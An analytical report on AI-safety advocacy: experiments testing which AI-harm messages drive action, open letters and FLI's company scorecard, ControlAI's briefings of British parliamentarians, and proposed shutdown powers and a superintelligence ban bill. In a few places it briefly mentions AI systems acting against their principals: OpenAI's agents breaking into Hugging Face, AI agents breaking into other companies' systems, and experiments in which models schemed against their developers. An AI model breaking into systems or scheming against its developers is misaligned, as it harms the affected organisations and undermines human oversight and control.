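Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and reported it in March 2026. It tested 11 arguments about harms from AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. It asked participants how willing they were to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

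Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which includes the lab's own account of the trial, describes environmental impacts as the "strongest predictor of willingness to act". Extinction came last. The lab put the harms on an index:

| Harm | Index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

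The index gives the leading harm a score of 100 and measures the others against it. Extinction's score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14% of people would act, or that talk of extinction put anyone off. If the index is proportional, a message about extinction would persuade an extra 1.4% of people to act if an environmental message persuaded an extra 10%, but only 0.14% if the environmental message persuaded 1%. The index is the same in both cases, so a campaigner cannot use it alone to work out how many more people a message would persuade.

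It also leaves out the margin of error. If the lab divided its participants evenly and each read about one harm, roughly 300 people read each argument. About a quarter of participants signed the petition, so the margin of error for the difference in signing rates between any two arguments would be around seven percentage points. A trial of this size can distinguish a very strong argument from a very weak one, but the ranking of the arguments in between could easily be due to chance.

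The petition is the trial's main advantage over the Seismic study. But the signing rate was far higher than the 3% that Battiston and colleagues recorded, probably in large part because the two teams offered their petitions differently. Battiston and colleagues sent people to another website, where they had to sign publicly. In its funding proposal, the lab listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would fail outside it.

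Waging Nonviolence uses the results to urge climate campaigners and their funders to support local opposition to data centres. The Climate Emergency Fund, which it praises for doing so, has also given money to Social Change Lab. The trial was preregistered and shouldn't be dismissed, but this funding link is a reason to look for an independent replication, preferably in the United States, where the argument over data centres is fiercest.

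The lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is a correlation, because the lab could assign arguments at random but not emotions. People who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier and readier to sign. Research on climate change has found a similar pattern. PsyPost's *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement* reports that anger was the strongest emotional predictor of activism, while sadness and fear mattered more for changes in people's own habits. Anger about human failings and inaction had the most consistent link with engagement.

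If anger moves people to act, environmental messages have an advantage that has little to do with how serious the harm is. People can be angry at a data centre's owner, or at the official who can refuse it permission. Warnings about extinction often describe what a future machine might do, which gives people less to be angry about. Campaigners could test whether these warnings work better if they instead stress that companies are knowingly taking the risk.

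### Bias, victims and fear

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has also run experiments on messages about AI. It published its recommendations in May 2026, but they are based on surveys of 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023 (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Participants read a short message, or nothing if they were in the control group, and then answered questions about bias in AI, their support for policies and their confidence that society could solve the problem.

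The FrameWorks Institute's messages all concerned AI's biases and the harm these do, particularly to black, brown and low-income communities. The second wave compared 12 messages. Some blamed companies for putting profit first, some appealed to fairness or rights, and others described a future in which AI served the public. FrameWorks advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. This advice seems to conflict with Social Change Lab's finding about anger, but both may be right. FrameWorks measured understanding and support for policies, and people can support a policy without being angry enough to campaign for it.

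AI safety organisations should be careful about borrowing this advice. FrameWorks did not compare messages about bias with messages about extinction, and its first wave of research took place before ChatGPT existed. It defines AI as a process for finding patterns in data, and treats the belief that AI "does not need human input" as a misconception to correct. That was reasonable in 2022, but a campaign about AI agents that break into other companies' systems has to explain that AI can act with little human input.

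Other experiments suggest that frightening messages can be effective. In one, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim and the other gave statistics. Every story increased concern, but the stories about individuals increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one about an imagined future event. The researchers measured concern, not action, so the result shows only that a danger can alarm people before it has happened.

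A study of 1,200 Americans by a master's student at Oxford found that fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Support for regulation depended even more on convincing people that regulation would work. Strong emotions, whether hopeful or fearful, made people more willing to read about the risks and discuss them. An organisation that wants a pause may therefore need a different message from one that wants testing requirements.

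Climate researchers have also found that a message's effect depends on the action being encouraged. In a large international trial, gloomy messages made people 12% more likely to share information on social media. None of the messages tested persuaded people to put more effort into a tree-planting task, and several reduced their effort. There may likewise be no single message about AI that works best for every action.

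### Whether to stop talking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and that campaigns must begin with harms people already recognise. Their first conclusion is reasonable advice for an organisation that has one sentence to persuade a random adult to sign a petition. Extinction ranked at or near the bottom in both the Seismic and Social Change Lab studies, which used different methods in different countries. None of the experiments described here found that it was the best message for producing action.

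Campaigners rarely have only one sentence to make their case. The argument that AI could cause human extinction has several steps, and someone hearing it for the first time may need to be persuaded that the danger is real before considering what to do about it. Parents don't need that persuasion to worry about their children. A single brief message therefore favours familiar harms, but a book or a three-hour interview may not. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that extinction has been prominent in the news since 2023 without producing a mass movement. This is fair evidence against expecting quick results, but headlines are also brief, and most people have probably never heard the whole argument.

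Averages can also mislead, because a new organisation needs a few people to volunteer every week, give large sums or change careers, whereas a petition needs only a little effort from many people. A message that recruited 1% of people and had no effect on the other 99% would come last in a MaxDiff test but could still build a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people in the AI safety community were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They regard this community as psychologically unusual, which may be true, but so are the people who run most campaigns.

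Their wider survey of about 10,000 people in five countries identifies two groups that would be particularly easy to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, fear for their own jobs and protest more than most people. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, sign petitions, and worry about AI as one of several threats to society, alongside climate change. The second group seems a natural audience for warnings about catastrophe, but the message test does not show how either group would respond, because the paper breaks down the results by characteristics such as age, sex and vote.

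The public's average response matters even less when the audience is small and specialised. More than 100 British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement on extinction. Unlike someone filling in an online survey, a legislator can spend an hour with an expert and have staff check the claims.

The experiments are also quickly becoming outdated. Seismic did its fieldwork in October 2025 and Social Change Lab published in March 2026, both before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. IPPR, a British think tank, says that public concern about AI is rising sharply and that people now see AI as one of the biggest global risks. Not all of this concern is about catastrophe. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, which surveyed 2,055 British adults in June 2026, found that the main reasons for cutting back were privacy and security. But Engagious found in July and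 August that the break-in made catastrophe plausible to conservatives, and having a recent example makes the danger less abstract than the one Seismic tested.

News can just as quickly change how people rank other harms. While Social Change Lab was collecting its data, a scandal broke over sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and many participants wrote angrily about children's safety. If an organisation plans a year's campaign around one survey, the public's concerns may change before the campaign ends.

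Field experiments would help because they measure what people do when they aren't being paid to read the messages. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a social media campaign, designed with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, that tested which messages best caught people's attention. An AI safety organisation that already buys advertising could run a similar trial cheaply by showing different messages to randomly chosen audiences and counting how many people write to their representatives.

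A message that brings in many people is of limited use if the policies they want wouldn't help with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with those risks. They compare this with how separate worries about clean air, wildlife and energy grew into a general environmental movement. They also admit that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would satisfy the public without giving governments any power over frontier models.

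The spillover seems most likely for harm to children, since a regulator that can test a chatbot for one dangerous behaviour can learn to test for others. It seems less likely for the environment, the best-performing theme in Social Change Lab's trial. In Uruguay, campaigners fought a Google data centre that would have used huge amounts of drinking water. Google shrank the project, dropped water cooling and went ahead. This was a success for the campaigners, but it would not make the AI systems in such a building safer.

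Nobody has yet shown how often people who join a campaign over one harm go on to support rules aimed at another. Researchers could test this by recruiting some people through a campaign about jobs, children or data centres, and others through a warning about extinction. Months later, they would ask both groups to contact a legislator about testing frontier models or prohibiting superintelligence. The campaign about jobs, children or data centres would probably recruit more people, but it would serve an AI safety organisation better only if enough of them also contacted the legislator.

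## Open letters, expert statements and company scorecards

An expert statement depends on who signs it, whereas an ordinary petition relies mainly on the number of signatures. Few voters or politicians can judge for themselves whether advanced AI might escape human control. If Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies say they are worried, people have a reason to take the question seriously even before they look at the arguments.

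### How organisers build a statement

Organisers keep the text short because each extra claim can give someone a reason not to sign. The statement CAIS published in May 2023 was 22 words long. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that brevity would help unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

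The organisers then recruit prominent signatories before publishing. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern, meaning that experts would know about each other's concern and know that others knew about it too. Researchers who fear extinction may stay quiet to avoid looking foolish, but they are more likely to speak up if respected colleagues have signed publicly.

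More than 800 people had signed FLI's October 2025 statement by the evening before its launch, according to People Matters, citing NBC News. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared at one minute past midnight, Washington time, which suggests that FLI had given reporters the text under an embargo. FLI then opened the list to the public. It had more than 15,000 signatures by that evening and more than 120,000 by early December, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

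A successful statement remains useful for years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the CAIS sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it the next month, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit. ControlAI later used wording from the CAIS sentence in its British campaign statement. Organisers have also aimed appeals at particular institutions, with the call for AI red lines at the United Nations and a September 2026 letter to the US Senate.

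### Four statements and what followed

| Date | Text | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Four paragraphs and a 12-page research agenda | Research on making AI safe and beneficial | More than 150 at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's founders |
| March 2023 | Several paragraphs | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio |
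| May 2023 | 22 words | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 120,000 by December 2025, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton |

FLI circulated the 2015 letter at its first conference. Max Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging the field's reputation. The letter therefore gave AI's benefits as much attention as its dangers. Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research the same week, but he was already one of its advisers, so the letter may not have prompted the donation.

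FLI published the March 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. No laboratory paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so even a six-month gap before the next training run would not have shown that the letter had worked. A year later, FLI observed that companies had instead made "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems".

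The letter did better at attracting attention. Some press coverage credited it with making governments treat AI as more urgent, and the British government soon chose one of the letter's signatories, the investor Ian Hogarth, to chair its new AI taskforce. But governments had also just seen from GPT-4 how quickly AI was improving, so it is hard to separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's.

CAIS's one-sentence statement of May 2023 asked for much less, and it has probably had more influence on what politicians say. When von der Leyen and Sunak quoted it, they accepted that extinction was a legitimate subject for governments without having to accept a particular policy.

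No government has adopted the prohibition proposed in FLI's 2025 statement. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Their support depends on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The companies are now closer to FLI's position than they were in 2023, but no evidence links this change to the statement, and none of them offered to stop first.

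### What a specific demand costs

The heads of three leading developers signed the May 2023 statement, although *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement posted on an online forum, noted that Meta's executives did not. The 2025 statement drew much less support from company leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies, counts six signatories among Anthropic's current staff, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only chief executive of the nine to sign. Executives could sign the 2023 statement without changing what their companies did, but supporting a prohibition would have meant opposing their companies' own plans.

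The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories of FLI's 2025 letter as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A specific demand seems to drive away the people who would lose out if it were met, but it may attract others more than a vague expression of concern would.

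The demand is also less specific than it looks. FLI did not define "broad scientific consensus" or explain who would measure public support. People can sign whether they expect superintelligence to be safe in ten years or never. The accompanying text in the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so signatories need not agree on the danger either.

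The March 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on AI systems above a technical threshold, and these specific terms gave people more to object to. Altman complained that it missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

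### Disputed names and executives who keep building

The list of signatories to FLI's March 2023 open letter initially embarrassed the organisation because it included people who had never signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly denied signing, and somebody had entered the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. FLI stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up on checks. The false entries gave reporters an easy reason to distrust the genuine ones. The CAIS statement had the advantage of a shorter list of well-known people, which was easier to verify.

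Critics also point out that some signatories were building the technology they warned about. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, the month he incorporated his AI company, xAI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter "virtue signalling". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and continued to train larger models.

A company could reply that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. This position is coherent, but also very convenient for the company. The signatures are more valuable as admissions, because a company whose chief executive has listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war will find it hard to dismiss the same warning from a critic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses executives' statements in this way. In Cumming's account, he contrasts their estimates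 of the risk of losing control, as high as one in three, with the one in a hundred million per year that he says nuclear regulators require.

It is more reasonable to suspect that talk of extinction is publicity for AI companies when their own chief executives sign a statement about it. But that doesn't explain why Hinton signed just after leaving Google, or why Meta, which could have had the same publicity, didn't sign.

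### What a list of experts can prove

A long list of qualified signatories shows that some serious scientists worry about extinction. It cannot show what share of scientists do, because the organisers choose whom to approach and rarely publish the refusals. A survey of a defined group of researchers is better evidence of that share, provided enough of them reply.

Readers of the CAIS statement cannot tell how worried each signatory is. People who put the risk of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both call it a global priority. The statement therefore supports the conclusion that many experts consider the risk large enough for governments to act on, but campaigners claim too much when they use it as evidence that experts expect catastrophe.

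Celebrity signatories make a list more newsworthy but weaken it as evidence. Bloomberg's headline put Prince Harry ahead of Hinton, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) also mentioned the celebrities first. Prince Harry signed as a member of the public, like most of the other 120,000 signatories, so his signature is relevant to the statement's condition of public support but is not evidence about its other condition, whether anyone can control superintelligence.

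### Grading the companies

A scorecard lets an organisation use expert opinion to pressure individual companies. FLI first published its AI Safety Index in late 2024. The fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The indicators include whether outside experts test a model before release, how well it does on safety benchmarks and whether employees can safely report problems.

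FLI's staff collect public documents, send each company a survey and give the evidence to seven outside experts. Each expert grades the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
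|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28 in July 2026, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. FLI had also added an expert to the panel and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use. The large gaps between companies are more informative, because the same panel graded them all on the same evidence.

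Even those gaps partly reflect how much each company discloses. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor safety. A careful but secretive company could get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot.

FLI says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, but several have campaigned on AI. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, and David Krueger initiated the CAIS statement. FLI also counts endorsement of its own 2025 statement as an indicator, so a company can improve its record by agreeing with FLI. The benefit seems small, since Z.ai got only a D for information sharing, the domain that includes this indicator.

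### How companies have responded

Most of the leading companies now cooperate with FLI to some extent. Three of seven answered its survey in July 2025, five of eight in December, and five of nine in 2026, when xAI failed to reply for the first time. The companies' public responses have been less informative. After the December 2025 grades, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their safety work in general terms, while xAI sent what looked like an automated message, "Legacy media lies", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025).

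Company conduct has changed most clearly on whistleblowing. In July 2025 FLI found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. Later that month the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps FLI assess these policies, began a campaign for other companies to publish theirs. Anthropic told FLI in its next survey response that it planned to share more soon, and published a policy in December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed this but noted that the policy covered only breaches of Anthropic's own safety framework.

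AIWI believes Anthropic acted without pressure from regulators or a scandal. However, California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was about to require large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. The scorecard, the campaign and the law all encouraged the same change, and no evidence shows how much each contributed. Other companies were less receptive. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine companies with published policies.

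Tegmark has said he wants the index to encourage a "race to the top" on safety. But FLI's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached specified danger levels. Tegmark accuses the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

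Several developers published fuller safety frameworks over the same period, but FLI notes that legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching. A low grade may embarrass a company into publishing a document, especially one that the law will soon require. But a company that pauses could lose its lead over competitors, and Anthropic kept first place in the index after weakening its promise to pause.

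## Briefing legislators one at a time

Open letters and scorecards reach legislators mostly through the news, but an organisation can also ask legislators for a meeting. ControlAI has published unusually full accounts of doing this in Britain. Its staff write to parliamentarians who have probably never heard of ControlAI, brief those who reply, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage supportive parliamentarians to speak in public, and help them with debates, amendments and bills.

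### From cold email to signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in September 2024. It first approached members with a known interest in AI, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). This was slow, and cold emails to other members worked better than expected. Persistent reminders annoyed nobody, and some members were grateful for them.

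Members had practical reasons to accept a briefing. An MP usually has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. More than 80% of the parliamentarians in the early briefings knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. They welcomed having 45 minutes to ask "silly questions".

The adviser usually begins with the CAIS statement on extinction and hands over the list of people who signed it. A member who has just read the names of Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies is more likely to ask why they are worried than to demand immediate proof that AI could kill everyone. The adviser then explains that developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers. The adviser argues for regulation by comparing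 AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling them.

Some members suspect that chief executives talk about extinction to attract investment. In reply, ControlAI points to Hinton, and to employees who were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. Other objections rest on assumptions that take longer to find. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous, and a staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Because an adviser cannot answer an objection they haven't heard, García Martínez recommends asking questions until such beliefs come out.

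The meeting ends with a request to sign the campaign statement, which calls for binding regulation and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. ControlAI learned to mention the request early. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" One legislator alone cannot stop superintelligence, but can sign a statement, ask a minister a question or write an article.

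García Martínez also advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a policy they could give up, to be competent and not just confident, and to make time for ordinary conversation. When an MP offered to queue for coffee before a short meeting, García Martínez said no in order to save time, but a colleague accepted. The colleague later explained that people who rush through their talking points seem to want to make a sale and leave.

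### How many signed, and how quickly

ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to a comparison of British campaigns by the forum user lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three advisers gathered the signatures through more than 160 meetings, over a period the comparison gives as sixteen months.

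About 48.5% of the people who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three in the first half of 2025. This rate covers only those who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. At this rate, all 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so people must have signed without a meeting or before it began.

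Emails from constituents account for a few of these. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Many of the rest may have come through colleagues. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because early signatories felt they were taking a risk. The number of supporters then grew steadily through further briefings until it reached 40 to 50. After that, existing supporters made introductions, and members who saw trusted colleagues on the list found it easier to join.

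The published totals support part of this account. One in three of the first 70 lawmakers signed, which gives about 23 signatures by mid-May 2025. The total had passed 100 by February 2026, so the monthly rate of new signatures had more than doubled. García Martínez writes that the message is now spreading "faster and faster", but the later totals don't show this. Nearly three months after the count of 125, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still put the number at "more than 125". ControlAI may not have updated its figure, but nothing published suggests that the rate is still increasing.

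Other things changed besides introductions. García Martínez mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, both of which made members more receptive. Nobody has separated the effect of these changes from that of the growing list of names.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's parliamentary work "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" campaigns they found in recent British politics. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded. They took their data on ControlAI from its own reports and staff, and let it comment on a draft. They declare this conflict of interest at the start and invite criticism.

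Their staffing figures allow a check on the efficiency claim. Three advisers worked for sixteen months, or four adviser-years, so the 125 signatures come to about 31 per adviser-year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years with one or two parliamentary staff. That is 22 to 45 supporters per staff-year, based on 5.5 to 11 staff-years of work.

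| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
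| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The other two campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months.

ControlAI's rate is good, but it falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range, and the upper estimate for the People's Pledge is nearly as good. This undermines the claim that ControlAI was exceptionally efficient. lgonza and the co-author also write that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but their table lists fewer parliamentary staff for Zero Hour.

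Small changes in the method lower ControlAI's rate further. Zero Hour's 246 supporters were all at Westminster, and counting only ControlAI's Westminster signatories reduces its rate from 31 to 23 per adviser-year. The comparison starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September adds one adviser-year and reduces the rate for all 125 signatories to 25.

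The best argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. When ControlAI started, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency, and tens of thousands of registered supporters helped it press MPs. Matching Zero Hour's rate on an unfamiliar subject is an achievement. However, Zero Hour asks members to back a particular bill, while ControlAI's statement asks for regulation that the government had already promised.

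A coalition of legislators can also lose many of its members in a single election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after ControlAI counted 125 signatories, so some of those in the devolved legislatures may have lost their seats.

Signatures per staff-year are a poor measure of a campaign's results, as the Big Ask shows. Friends of the Earth used far more staff for each MP it recruited and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, but it also got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The government announced a climate change bill eighteen months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became the world's first binding national climate law.

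### Debates and a shutdown power

ControlAI's supporters soon raised the subject in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support. Short debates of this kind require a minister to answer, but they end without a vote and don't oblige the minister to act.

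The next attempt could have changed the law. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12, or NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if three conditions held:

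1. Something had compromised an important network or information system.
2. An AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise.
3. The compromise was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and operators could have gone to the High Court. NC12 would also have required the government to report every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

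The Commons debated it on 16 June. The Labour MP Melanie Ward argued that the government must be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated companies when a compromised system threatened national security, including orders to "cease using and isolate an AI model". Hansard (2026) records that Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss it further, and the bill passed without a vote on NC12. The government won all three votes that MPs held on other amendments. The closest was 246 to 162, according to a summary by the MP Valerie Vaz (2026).

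Narayan's answer dealt with the legal power to order a shutdown but not with preparation for one. NC12 would have required operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse. Without such duties, a minister could order a shutdown and find that nobody knew how to carry it out quickly.

The idea continued in the Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat whom ControlAI lists among its supporters, proposed similar emergency powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Peers were still tabling amendments for the bill's committee stage in late August.

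### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which goes much further than the statement that parliamentarians had signed. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain, restrict the work leading up to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

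The drafters had to define a technology that does not yet exist, and they defined it by its effect on authority rather than by its intelligence or computing power. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the ban would cover systems able to seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. This describes the danger well, but a developer might not know that a system met the definition until after building it. The ban would therefore depend heavily on the restrictions on earlier work.

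The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in this form. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual legislator rather than the government. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves such bills 13 Fridays a session, when bills whose sponsors did well in a ballot usually go first. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out, and supporters need at least 100 votes to force an end to the debate. Only about 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, and signing it did not commit them to a ban.

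The UK government has said that a ban on superintelligent AI is not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It has also not delivered the binding regulation that the campaign statement asks for. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute, which studies the capabilities of advanced models.

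Sponsors often use private members' bills to publicise an issue or to show the government what a law might look like. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and notes that AI policy now has a cabinet post under the new prime minister. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed that she welcomed the post. Neither offers evidence that the campaign led to its creation. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but most of its contacts are backbenchers and peers, while AI companies have far more access to ministers.

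### Taking the method abroad

ControlAI has repeated the method in Canada, Germany and the United States. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

A hearing gives campaigners more time than a briefing and puts their evidence on the public record. It also lets members question them alongside people who disagree. Miotti's list consists mainly of people who share ControlAI's concerns, so it does not show how well their arguments withstood opposition. The hearings suggest that the method can work outside Westminster, and that one adviser can find a receptive audience in a parliament where few others raise the subject.

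Standing out is harder in Washington. ControlAI's American team, little more than one full-time person, met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. Another organisation had already tried something similar there with a larger team and a more demanding request.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It asked them to consider a model bill under which developers of advanced AI would need a licence, independent auditors would evaluate their systems, and the government would have emergency powers. CAIP also drafted smaller measures on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers, and demonstrated AI's dangers to staffers. It closed in 2025 when it ran out of money.

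CAIP's former staff do not claim to know how much they achieved. Their clearest results are the edits that three congressional offices accepted to draft bills. One of the edits gave a safety office wider powers. Tom Kean Jr., a congressman whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned AI companies about their security commitments in language that resembled CAIP's candidate survey. ControlAI has gained far more public supporters from its meetings, but it has not yet got its wording into British law. The numbers of signatures and meetings therefore do not show which organisation had more influence.

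One former employee blames both CAIP and its funders for the closure. CAIP hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders said these failings mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy, and the employee came to give them more weight.

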